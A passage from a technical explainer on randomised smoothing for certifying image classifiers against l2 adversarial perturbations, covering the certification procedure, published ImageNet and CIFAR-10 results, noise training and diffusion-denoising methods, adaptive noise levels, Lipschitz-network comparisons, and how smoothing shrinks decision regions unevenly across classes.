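1. Classify a pilot sample of 100 noisy copies, and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify a main sample of 100,000 fresh noisy copies, and count the votes for the candidate.
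3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true share. This is the share at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The votes that choose the class have to be separate from the votes that estimate its share. If the same votes did both, any luck that helped the class win would also inflate the estimate. The first sample can be small because most of the votes usually go to one class. Choosing the wrong class rarely does harm, since a class with a true share below one half almost always leads to an abstention.

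The procedure counts all votes for other classes as votes for one rival, which turns the multi-class formula back into σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues report that these votes more often go to a single runner-up than spread evenly over the other classes, so this usually makes the certified radius only slightly smaller.

Suppose that σ = 0.5 and the candidate gets 99,000 of the 100,000 votes. With α = 0.001, the lower bound on its share is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, the certified radius is about 1.15. If the share were known to be exactly 99%, the radius would be 1.16, so sampling uncertainty reduces it only slightly here. With only 100 copies in the main sample, 99 votes would certify a radius of about 0.67. A candidate needs about 50,500 of 100,000 votes to get any certified radius.

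Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If the true share is p, the probability that all n copies agree is pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives a lower bound of α^(1/n) and a largest possible radius of σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)):

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest radius at α = 0.001 | At σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
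| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

At the bottom of the table, using ten times as many copies increases the certified radius by only about half a σ. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 copies, but their formula gives about 220,000. The practical way to certify a larger radius is to raise σ, but that makes the noisy copies harder to classify.

### The 2019 ImageNet results

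Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet images at each of three noise levels, then certified 500 validation images with noise of the same size. The table gives the clean accuracy of each smoothed classifier and its certified accuracy at increasing l2 radii:

| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
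| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

The zeros appear because, at σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote among 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 0.95. Certified accuracy at radius 1 is therefore zero, however robust the classifier is.

With the best σ chosen for each radius, the paper's headline certified accuracies are 49%, 37%, 19% and 12% at radii of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The summary table lists the corresponding clean accuracies as 67%, 57%, 57% and 44%. The 57% at radius 2 must be an error, because that row lists σ = 0.5, which can't certify a radius of 2 with this many samples. In the detailed results, the 19% belongs to σ = 1, where clean accuracy is 44%.

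A perturbation of l2 length 1 could change one pixel value by 255 brightness levels, 100 values by 25 levels each or 1,000 values by 8. These are small changes to an ImageNet image, and certifying robustness to them lowered clean accuracy considerably. But random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, and no certified defence other than smoothing, including its early form PixelDP, had worked on full-size ImageNet images. Later training methods and denoisers have pushed these figures much higher.

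Cohen and colleagues call the results "approximate" certified accuracies because each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Their correction for this would lower the 49% by only about one point. The small number of test images adds more uncertainty, with a standard error of about two points.

On CIFAR-10, where other certified defences were practical, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with the method of Wong and colleagues (2018), which proves bounds on the network itself. With the same small ResNet, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. With a 110-layer base classifier, it certified more at every radius. The two guarantees aren't quite equivalent, since the rival method's certificates have no probability of failure. However, its proofs constrain the network heavily, while smoothing needs only the votes and can use any network that classifies noisy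 images well.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every input less than R from the original in l2 distance. (Other norms need separate arguments.) That class may still be wrong. Cohen and colleagues found that on ImageNet, with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per image, the smoothed classifier gave the wrong class by a statistically clear lead for 30% of the images. Any lead implies a positive radius under the multi-class formula, so nearly all of those wrong answers are also provably stable over some distance.

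The guarantee does not cover the base classifier's prediction on the original input or on a single noisy copy. A perturbation well inside the certified radius may still change either one.

A confidence level of 1 − α means that, for any one image, the procedure has a probability of at most α of returning a radius that is too large. This probability comes only from the random noise drawn during certification, so it isn't the probability that an attack succeeds. If the bound on the vote share is valid, no attack inside the radius can change the smoothed classifier's prediction, however much computation the attacker uses.

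In use, the system also has to estimate which class the smoothed classifier would return, which takes far fewer samples than certifying a radius. Cohen and colleagues compare the top two vote counts and abstain unless the lead is too large to be chance. With 100 noisy copies and α = 0.001, if only two classes get votes, the winner needs at least 67 votes. On ordinary ImageNet images at σ = 0.25, they abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Using only 100 copies lost little accuracy, because most of the abstentions were on images the smoothed classifier would have got wrong anyway.

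An attacker can make the system abstain without leaving the certified radius. Suppose σ = 0.25 and the correct class has a true share of 99%, which certifies a radius of 0.58. A perturbation of length 0.5 can't change the winner, but in the worst case it cuts the winning share to 63%. In a vote over 100 copies, the winner would then get fewer than 67 votes about three times in four, and the system would abstain. More copies would help, and Cohen and colleagues also suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead. By the two-class formula, the share in this example stays above 80% for every perturbation shorter than 0.37, and at 80% a vote over 100 copies almost always gives an answer.

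## How can a classifier be made accurate on noisy inputs?

The certificate holds for any base classifier, but it is of little use unless the classifier recognises noisy images. A certified radius of σ requires the correct class to win 84% of the vote, and a radius of 2σ requires 98%. An ordinary network falls far short of this because every copy in the vote is far noisier than its training images. This is why the random self-ensemble did so badly when its network had not been trained with noise.

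A majority vote over noisy copies of an image can't correct the network's errors if they all favour the same wrong class. A network that wasn't trained on heavy noise may assign nearly every noisy image to one class. The smoothed classifier's predictions are then stable, with large certified radii, but only about one in ten is correct on CIFAR-10. The remedies are to train the network on noisy images or to remove most of the noise before classification.

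### Training for the vote

Write F(x)_y for the probability that the base network gives to the correct class y, and F̂(x) for the average of F(x + σZ) over the noise. Cohen and colleagues used Gaussian data augmentation with the same σ as in the vote, which means minimising

E[ −log F(x + σZ)_y ]

Salman and colleagues (2019) added adversarial training, in a method called SmoothAdv. Its attack looks for the perturbation that does the most damage to the averaged output:

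max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of −log F̂(x + δ)_y

The network then trains on noisy copies of x + δ. F̂ is an average, so the attack has to average over several draws of the noise, as expectation over transformation (EOT) does.

MACER, which Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs no attack. It puts the certified radius itself into the loss:

−log F̂(x)_y + λ·max(γ − R(x), 0)

R(x) is the multi-class radius from the previous section, computed from F̂ instead of vote counts so that it has a usable gradient. The second term applies only to images that the smoothed network already classifies correctly, and it does not reward increasing the radius beyond γ. This limit keeps training stable, because the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without bound as a share approaches 1.

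Consistency regularisation, published by Jeong and Shin in the same year, adds two penalties to the loss of Cohen and colleagues:

λ·E[ KL(F̂(x) ‖ F(x + σZ)) ] + η·H(F̂(x))

The first term is small when the network makes similar predictions on all noisy copies of an image. A network could achieve that by giving every class the same probability on every input, so the second term penalises the entropy H of the average prediction, which is largest when the probabilities are equal.

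All three methods improve considerably on plain noise training, and by similar amounts. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) collected published results in which plain noise training certified 43% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, SmoothAdv 57.6%, consistency regularisation 58.1% and MACER 59.0%. Extra training data raised SmoothAdv to 63.4%, a bigger difference than any between the three methods. The methods differ more in how much training they need. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) reports that SmoothAdv and MACER can take about eight times as much training as plain noise training.

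### A denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier

Someone who already has a good classifier may not want to retrain it for every noise level. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and other colleagues proposed in 2020, puts a denoiser D in front of it and treats the two together as the base classifier:

f(x + σZ) = f_clf(D(x + σZ))

The certificate needs no change, because its proof makes no assumptions about f. The denoiser can learn to recover the clean pixels by minimising

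E[ ‖D(x + σZ) − x‖² ]

or it can learn to preserve the classifier's answer by minimising the stability loss

E[ −log F(D(x + σZ))_c ], where c is the class that f_clf gives to the clean image

In a photo of a bird, the pixel loss counts an error in the sky as much as an equal error on the bird, while the stability loss counts only errors that affect the classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the stability loss gave better results on its own.

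The early denoisers were too weak. Denoised smoothing certified 41% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, slightly less than noise training, and 33% of ImageNet images, compared with 49% for noise training.

### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a published diffusion model and changed nothing else. As in diffusion purification, the model expects images of the form √ā·x + √(1 − ā)·Z, where ā depends on the timestep. Randomised smoothing produces x + σZ instead. Multiplying that by √ā gives √ā·x + √ā·σZ, and the two match when √ā·σ = √(1 − ā), or

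σ² = (1 − ā)/ā

The procedure for each noisy copy is then:

1. Find the timestep t* at which ā = 1/(1 + σ²).
2. Add the smoothing noise to the image and multiply the result by √ā, giving x_t*.
3. Run the diffusion network once to get an estimate ε̃ of the noise, and compute x̂ = (x_t* − √(1 − ā)·ε̃)/√ā.
4. Give x̂ to the ordinary classifier and count its vote.

These diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 1, so σ has to be doubled before it is matched to ā. On the usual scale, σ = 0.25 corresponds to ā = 0.8, σ = 0.5 to ā = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 to ā = 0.2. One diffusion model covers every noise level, whereas noise training needs a new classifier for each.

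On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with BEiT, a classifier of 305 million that gets 88.6% of clean images right without smoothing. The table gives certified accuracy by l2 radius, measured on 1,000 images:

| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
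| 1.00 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 1 was 54.3%, up from 37% for Cohen and colleagues, and clean accuracy was 77.1%, up from 57%. The advantage disappears at large radii. At radius 3, the best specially trained method in the comparison, an ensemble, did better, with a certified accuracy of 23.4%. Part of that gap may come from the number of votes. With the 10,000 noisy copies used here, an image can have at most three wrong votes and still be certified at radius 3 when σ = 1.0. With the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used, it could have about a hundred.

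### Why one denoising step can beat many

Diffusion models normally remove noise in many steps, adding a little fresh noise along the way. This makes sharper images, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers recognised them less often than the blurry images made in a single step. At σ = 1.0, the many-step process could turn the original image into a realistic image of something else.

The proposed explanation is that the first denoising step already has all the available information about the original image, and fresh noise in later steps can only destroy some of it. That noise can also split the classifier's vote, which reduces the certified radius. Suppose the information left in a noisy picture of a cat gives a 60% chance that it shows a cat and a 40% chance that it shows a dog. Many random steps pick one possibility and fill in the details, so about 40% of the denoised images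 show a dog. The cat wins with 60% of the vote, which certifies a radius of only 0.25σ. A single step returns something like the average of the possibilities. If the classifier consistently labels that average as a cat, the cat label may get almost every vote.

The problem seems to be randomness more than the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried a sampler that takes 18 steps without adding noise and calls the diffusion network 35 times. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 1.0, it raised the accuracy of a Wide ResNet from 35.8% to 53.8%, and that of a vision transformer (ViT) from 50.8% to 54.0%. The Wide ResNet may gain more because blur reduces its accuracy more. These figures are accuracies on denoised images, and no certificates were computed. Certification with this sampler would take about 35 times as much computation because of the extra calls.

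Diffusion training helps even with only one denoising step. Carlini and colleagues trained seven denoisers on different ranges of noise and tested each with the same ViT. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only on that noise level, 68.1% with one trained on three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full diffusion range. It was 16.2% with a denoiser trained only on σ = 0.25, so a specialised denoiser, like an ordinary classifier, performs poorly on noise it was not trained on.

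### How much is due to the denoiser?

The main comparison changes the denoiser, the classifier and the training data at once. Carlini and colleagues certified 63.0% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.5 using a ViT pretrained on a much larger set of images. With a Wide ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, they certified 55.7%, below SmoothAdv and MACER. Fine-tuning that Wide ResNet on denoised images raised the share to 63.8% without any outside data.

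Jeong and Shin compare the methods more fairly by giving each the same pretrained classifier. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, noise training certified 55.3% of CIFAR-10 images, diffusion denoising 59.8% and consistency regularisation 60.7%. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1, the figures were 24.4%, 31.0% and 31.2%, in the same order. Diffusion denoising therefore certified about as many images as the best training method. It also had higher clean accuracy (89.5% against 84.9% at σ = 0.25) and did not require training the classifier on noise. A large part of the improvement in published results comes from better classifiers.

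### Smoothing again after denoising

A denoised image still contains errors, and an ordinary classifier may be sensitive to them. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore makes several copies of each denoised image and adds a second, weaker round of noise to them. A classifier trained on noisy images assigns class probabilities to each copy, and the class with the highest average probability becomes one vote in the main count. The certificate still depends only on the first round of noise, because everything after it counts as part of the base classifier.

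The second round adds little computing time. For one ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies, Zhang and colleagues measured 553 seconds for the single denoising step and 11 seconds for classification by a ResNet-50. An earlier method, DensePure, instead repeated the many-step denoising with different random seeds and took a vote, which multiplies the denoising time.

Zhang and colleagues report that local smoothing raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1 from 39.4% to 43.6%. Their headline ImageNet figures, 48.2% at radius 1 and 53.0% at radius 1.5, are harder to accept as printed. Any prediction certified at radius 1.5 is also certified at radius 1, so the best accuracy at radius 1 can't be lower than at 1.5.

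Two designs from 2025 change the denoising. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* merges the denoiser and the classifier into one network. The network learns similar representations for an image at neighbouring noise levels, then classifies a noisy image in a single pass. The paper reports better certified accuracy on ImageNet than Carlini and colleagues achieved. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* returns to denoising in many steps, with guidance that adapts to the image, and uses differential privacy to keep a certificate.

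### Choosing the noise level for each image

Published results usually give the best σ for each radius, but anyone deploying a classifier has to choose σ before knowing which radius matters. Noise of σ = 1.0 may leave one image recognisable but not another. Simply letting σ depend on the image invalidates the proof, because the vote shares before and after a perturbation could then come from different amounts of noise. Jeong and Shin note that later work found that several early schemes of this kind gave invalid certificates.

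Their own solution is a cascade. It starts with the largest σ and accepts the answer if one class has more than half the vote. Otherwise it moves to the next smaller σ, and it abstains if no level gives a majority. If the cascade stops at level k with class A, the certified radius is the smaller of two quantities:

- σ_k·Φ⁻¹(p_A), the usual radius at the level where it stopped;
- the smallest σ_j·Φ⁻¹(1 − p_B) over all the larger noise levels j and all other classes B.

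The second protects against a perturbation that makes an earlier level switch from abstaining to being confidently wrong. For example, a cascade has two levels, with σ = 1.0 and σ = 0.25. For one image, the first level abstains, with 30% of its votes for a wrong class, and the second accepts the right class with 99% of its votes. The second level alone would certify a radius of 0.58. But a perturbation of length 0.52 might be enough to give the wrong class a majority at the first level, so the cascade certifies only 0.52.

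Compared with using σ = 1.0 alone, cascading three noise levels on ImageNet raised clean accuracy from 30.6% to 69.0% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 20.6% to 26.6%. The baseline accuracy was low because Jeong and Shin used a smaller classifier than Carlini and colleagues.

A cascade works only if a level abstains when it is likely to be wrong. On CIFAR-10, the single classifier at σ = 1.0 made no confident choice on 43.8% of images and was confidently wrong on 7.6%. The cascade cut the first figure to 5.0% but raised the second to 14.5%. Jeong and Shin therefore fine-tuned the diffusion model as well. Where the classifier is right or unsure, they minimise the Brier loss,

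‖F(D(x + σZ)) − e_y‖²

where e_y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Where two noisy copies of an image both lead to the same wrong class, another loss pushes one of the two answers away from it, so that the votes spread out and the level abstains. Together with the cascade, this brought clean accuracy on ImageNet to 72.5% and certified accuracy at radius 1 to 27.5%.

Another weakness of the cascade, which Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) point out in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, is that it always uses the largest σ that gives a majority, even if a smaller one would certify a larger radius. If an image's top class gets 60% of the vote at σ = 1.0, the cascade certifies a radius of 0.25, even if the same class would get 99% at σ = 0.25, which gives a radius of 0.58.

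Sun and colleagues train a second network to predict the best σ for an image, and smooth that network too. The second network's certificate gives a radius R_σ within which the predicted σ can't change. Within that radius σ is constant, so the ordinary proof applies to the classifier and gives a radius R_c. The final radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c. Each certificate gets half of the permitted failure probability, which keeps the total at α.

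Choosing σ adds about 60% to the computation needed for a prediction. Sun and colleagues report relative gains in certified accuracy over earlier methods that adapt the noise. On CIFAR-10, the gains are 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. (A relative gain of 15.7% would turn 30% into 34.7%.) On ImageNet, they are 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

### Training on the denoiser's worst mistakes

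Denoised images differ systematically from the clean ones a classifier has learned from, a mismatch known as covariate shift. Hedayatnia and colleagues trace it to errors in the noise estimate. If ε is the true noise and ε̃ the diffusion model's estimate, the denoised image is

x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̃)

so any error in the estimate grows with σ. Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned classifiers on denoised images with ordinary random noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues instead look for noise that leads to a bad result, and choose the classifier's weights φ by

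min over φ of E[ max over ε of −log F_φ(x̂(ε))_y ]

In practice, the method draws random noise, moves each of its values by a small step η in the direction that raises the loss, denoises the image and trains on the result. One such step per image was enough on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

This resembles ordinary adversarial training. The diffusion model receives √ā·(x + σε), so adding Δ to the noise has the same effect as adding σΔ to the image. At σ = 0.5, the CIFAR-10 setting of η = 0.1 can shift every pixel value by 0.05, a perturbation with an l2 length of about 2.8. The method is therefore similar to SmoothAdv with a denoiser in front, except that it attacks one noisy copy rather than the average over many.

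On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it raised certified accuracy from 55.8% to 62.8% at radius 0.5 and from 42.8% to 46.6% at radius 1, compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same ResNet-110. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy from 59% to 64% at radius 1 and from 22% to 29% at radius 3.

These are the highest published figures in this comparison at larger radii, but they come from small samples of 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, with standard errors of about two and five points respectively. Hedayatnia and colleagues also started from an unusually strong baseline. In their tests, ordinary fine-tuning certified 42.8% at radius 1, compared with 36.4% for the fine-tuned Wide ResNet of Carlini and colleagues, so they had much of their lead over the older result before they applied the new objective.

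### What denoising does to other tasks

Many vision systems use one large pretrained network for several tasks. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, placed a diffusion denoiser in front of DINOv2, a network of this kind, and measured the effect on clean images. They denoised each image once, without a vote. The results for the largest version of the network were:

| Task and measure | Original image | Low noise | High noise |
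|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 97.5% | 98.0% | 83.5% |
| Segmentation, overlap with the true regions | 76.9% | 77.0% | 63.2% |
| Depth estimation, error (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Image retrieval, mean average precision | 88.9% | 88.6% | 66.5% |

Denoising harmed depth estimation most, increasing its error by 57%. A blurred or partly invented image may still show a recognisable boat, but estimating the boat's outline and distance from the camera requires details that the denoiser has lost. In one example, denoising removed the boat and left the segmentation map empty. Larger networks performed better overall, but denoising worsened their results by about as much.

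Under this diffusion model's standard noise schedule, σ is about 1.0 at the high setting and about 0.02 at the low one. The low setting is harmless because it has very little effect. Even a unanimous vote among 100,000 noisy copies at that σ could not certify a radius of 0.1. When attacks could change each pixel by at most 3/255, accuracy under the low setting was 46.3% against PGD and 2.2% against a stronger attack that also varied the image with random transformations.

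The high setting withstood every attack that Belousov and colleagues tried. But their attacks used only one draw of the diffusion noise per step, and averaging over many draws might have made the attacks stronger.

### Certified accuracies side by side

The main alternative for certifying l2 robustness is to build a network, without noise, in which no layer can move two inputs further apart. The newest example is LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). The next table compares it with the smoothing methods. In the σ column, "best" means the best result at each radius among σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, except that Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 0.5 and 1.0 on ImageNet.

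| Method | Year | Extra data | σ | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 2019 | none | best | 43.0% | 22.0% | 49.0% | 19.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 2019 | none | best | 57.6% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 27.0% |
| MACER | 2020 | none | best | 59.0% | 38.0% | 57.0% | 25.0% |
| Consistency regularisation | 2020 | none | best | 58.1% | 37.8% | 50.0% | 24.0% |
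| Denoised smoothing | 2020 | none | best | 41.0% | 19.0% | 33.0% | – |
| Diffusion denoising, unchanged classifier | 2022 | pretraining | best | 63.0% | 32.1% | 71.1% | 29.5% |
| Diffusion denoising, fine-tuned Wide ResNet | 2022 | none | best | 63.8% | 36.4% | – | – |
| Cascade with a fine-tuned denoiser | 2023 | pretraining | all three | 40.5% | 25.0% | 44.0% | 14.1% |
| Training on the denoiser's mistakes | 2025 | pretraining on ImageNet | best | 62.8% | 46.6% | 74% | 40% |
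| LipNeXt | 2026 | generated images on CIFAR-10 | no noise | 55.8% at 0.42 | – | 41.2% at 0.14 | 22.4% at 1 |

The cascade looks weak here partly because its row describes a single classifier, while the "best" rows may use a different σ in each column. Jeong and Shin object to this because choosing the right σ for each image is itself hard. For example, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 29.5% at radius 2, but the classifier that reached 29.5% certified only 50.0% at radius 0.5.

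### Against networks with limited slopes

If a network's scores can change by at most K times the distance its input moves, a two-class score of f(x) can't change sign within a radius of |f(x)|/K. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives an upper bound on K, but this bound is often so loose that the radius is too small to be useful. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. LipNeXt uses orthogonal weight matrices and shifts features between neighbouring positions. It uses shifts because Hu and colleagues prove that they are the only length-preserving convolutions on a single channel, apart from a possible change of sign. Their weight updates keep the matrices orthogonal, which allowed them to train networks of up to two billion parameters.

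The two approaches use the same norm, so their certificates can be compared directly, though they are usually reported at different radii. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, LipNeXt's best certified accuracies are 73.2%, 59.2% and 45.9% at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (0.14, 0.28 and 0.42). The fine-tuned Wide ResNet of Carlini and colleagues, which uses smoothing and also no outside data, reached 76.7% at 0.25 and 63.8% at 0.5. A prediction certified at one radius is also certified at every smaller one, so smoothing is ahead at all three of LipNeXt's radii. Its clean accuracy is similar, at 85.9% against at most 85.0% for LipNeXt.

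Training on images generated by a diffusion model narrows the gap. The largest LipNeXt trained this way classified 92.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and certified 81.7% and 68.6% at the two smaller radii and 55.8% at 0.42. This may be the fairer comparison, because smoothing also uses a diffusion model, as its denoiser. The Wide ResNet is still ahead at 0.42, but its published figures at the two smaller radii vary too much to show which model is better there.

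On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1 and 41.0% clean accuracy, well below the 37% and 57% of the smoothed ResNet-50 from 2019. Neither used extra data. LipNeXt's certificate, however, has no probability of failure and needs one pass through the network instead of thousands.

### Against adversarial training

A comparison with adversarial training is much less direct. Brau and colleagues cite a record of 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it is for l∞ perturbations of the usual 8/255, while the certificates here cover l2 perturbations. An l∞ perturbation of that size has an l2 length of at most 1.74, so any image with a certified l2 radius of 1.75 is safe from it. At σ = 1.0, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 32.0% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius, with 60.0% clean accuracy.

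The gap between 32% and 74% doesn't measure the difference in robustness, because the first figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the second, a measured accuracy, is an upper bound. The lower bound holds up to a small failure probability and sampling error, and the smoothed classifier may resist many attacks its certificate doesn't cover. The l2 radius also has to cover many perturbations an l∞ attacker isn't allowed to make, and the two networks learned from very different amounts of data. A fair comparison of measured robustness would require training both networks on the same images and attacking both in the same norm, averaging gradients over the noise for the smoothed one.

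## What does smoothing do to decision regions and to accuracy?

A vote over noisy copies of an input leaves a flat decision boundary in place and removes thin slivers. Most boundaries are somewhere in between, curved enough that the vote moves them.

Suppose a class occupies a disc in the plane, and an input sits exactly on its edge. The tangent line at that point splits the noisy copies evenly. The disc covers only part of one side of the line, so fewer than half of the copies land in the disc and the class loses the vote. An input has to lie some way inside the edge before the class gets half the votes, so smoothing shrinks the disc and adds the lost area to the surrounding class's region.

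### How far a curved boundary moves

The principal curvatures κ₁, …, κ_{d−1} measure how sharply a boundary bends in d − 1 perpendicular directions. On a ball of radius R, each of them is 1/R. At distances y₁, …, y_{d−1} along the tangent plane, the boundary has dropped away from the plane by about ½(κ₁y₁² + … + κ_{d−1}y_{d−1}²). Gaussian noise makes each y² equal to σ² on average. For small σ, the boundary therefore moves towards its centre of curvature by about

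(σ²/2)(κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κ_{d−1})

At σ = 0.25, smoothing shrinks the radius of a disc from 1 to about 0.97. Where the boundary is saddle-shaped, curvatures of opposite sign can cancel, so that the boundary hardly moves.

With two classes, randomised smoothing performs one step of the Merriman-Bence-Osher scheme, which mathematicians use to simulate motion by mean curvature. In this motion, each point of a surface moves at a speed equal to the sum of its curvatures. *Statistical exponential formulas for homogeneous diffusion* (2014) describes each step of the scheme as solving the heat equation and then thresholding the result. Averaging over the noise is heat flow for a time σ²/2, and a two-class majority vote is a threshold at one half. *Convergence of Diffusion Generated Motion to Motion by Mean Curvature* (Swartz, 2017) proves that the scheme converges to the true motion and establishes the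 rate. The small-σ formula can fail for a single large step, which may remove a region altogether.

### A class that occupies a ball

If a class's base region is a ball, noisy copies of an input are most likely to land inside it when the input is at the centre. The smoothed classifier never returns that class if the ball's radius is smaller than the median length of the noise, because fewer than half of the noisy copies of even the centre land inside. In two dimensions, the noise is shorter than r with probability 1 − e^(−r²/2σ²), so the median is σ√(2 ln 2), or about 1.18σ. In 3,072 dimensions at σ = 0.25, the median is about 13.9.

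Larger balls remain but shrink, in high dimensions to a radius close to √(R² − (d − 1)σ²), where R is the original radius. At σ = 0.25, a CIFAR-10 ball of radius 20 shrinks to 14.4 and one of radius 15 to less than 6.

A radius of 13.9 is large, equal to the distance between two images whose pixel values differ by 0.25 (root mean square). Networks trained on noise at σ = 0.25 still recognise most CIFAR-10 images, so their classes can't occupy balls of that size. A region can instead be narrow in a few directions and extend very far in the rest. A region that is round in only ten directions and unlimited in the other 3,062 vanishes when its radius is below 0.76, rather than 13.9. The cross-sections by Fawzi and colleagues look more like this than like a ball, since they are nearly flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few.

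### Unequal losses between classes

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, used this geometry to argue that smoothing harms some classes much more than others. Their theorems assume that a class keeps an input whenever it gets at least 1/c of the votes, where c is the number of classes. No class can win with less, so the assumption favours the class, and the true shrinkage is at least as large as the theorems say. A region inside a ball of radius R then vanishes once

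σ > R√(c/d)

For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, this bound shows that smoothing removes balls of radius up to 4.4. The bound is loose in high dimensions. An exact calculation of the vote share shows that smoothing removes every ball of radius less than 13.6, even if 10% of the votes is enough to win.

A second theorem concerns regions that extend to infinity inside a cone. These regions don't vanish, but their tip recedes in proportion to σ. On CIFAR-10, the theorem applies to cones with a half-angle of up to 83°, close to the 90° of a half-space. With two classes and σ = 0.25, the tip recedes by about 13.9 for a half-angle of 45° and by about 1.7 for 83°.

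Mohapatra and colleagues also conclude that if a class region lies within the volume spanned by the training images, it loses all its certificates at σ ≥ 0.71, whatever the dimension. But Cohen and colleagues certified ImageNet predictions at σ = 1.0, so the class regions of those networks must extend well outside that volume. The theorems are correct for balls and cones, but it is unclear how closely real class regions resemble either.

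The experiments show a large imbalance whatever its cause. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on noise and smoothed them with the same σ. Their average radius over all images counts a misclassified image as zero:

| σ | Worst class | Best class | Average radius, all images | Average radius, correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
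| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

Between σ = 0.12 and σ = 1.0, the accuracy gap between the best and worst classes doubled from 26 to 52 percentage points. Cats were the worst class at both noise levels. Beyond σ = 0.5, the average radius of correctly classified images kept growing, but the average radius over all images stopped rising and then fell.

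*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) later found the same trend. With results averaged over eight runs, the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten CIFAR-10 classes rose from 7.6 points at σ = 0.12 to 12.2 at σ = 0.5, while on MNIST it stayed below one point. This confirms the imbalance on CIFAR-10 but not the geometric explanation for it. Cats were already the hardest class at low noise, and noise may simply hide the details that distinguish them from dogs.

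### What noisy training repairs

Mohapatra and colleagues also smoothed networks that had not been trained on noise. On ImageNet, the accuracy of the median class fell from 78% without noise to 52% at σ = 0.12, 10% at 0.25 and 0% at 0.5. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, at least three quarters of the classes had 0% accuracy, while the best had 72%. They attribute this imbalance to the vote. But a network that can't recognise noisy images would do badly whatever the shape of its decision regions, so these figures are weak evidence that smoothing shrinks those regions.

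Training on noise helps because it enlarges the base regions of compact classes, which offsets some of the shrinkage. To see whether better training could remove the imbalance, Mohapatra and colleagues used several noisy copies of each image per training step. Each entry gives the accuracy of the worst class, then that of the best:

| Noisy copies per image | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
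|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67–94% | 55–90% | 46–84% | 22–73% |
| 10 | 76–96% | 68–92% | 51–84% | 28–74% |
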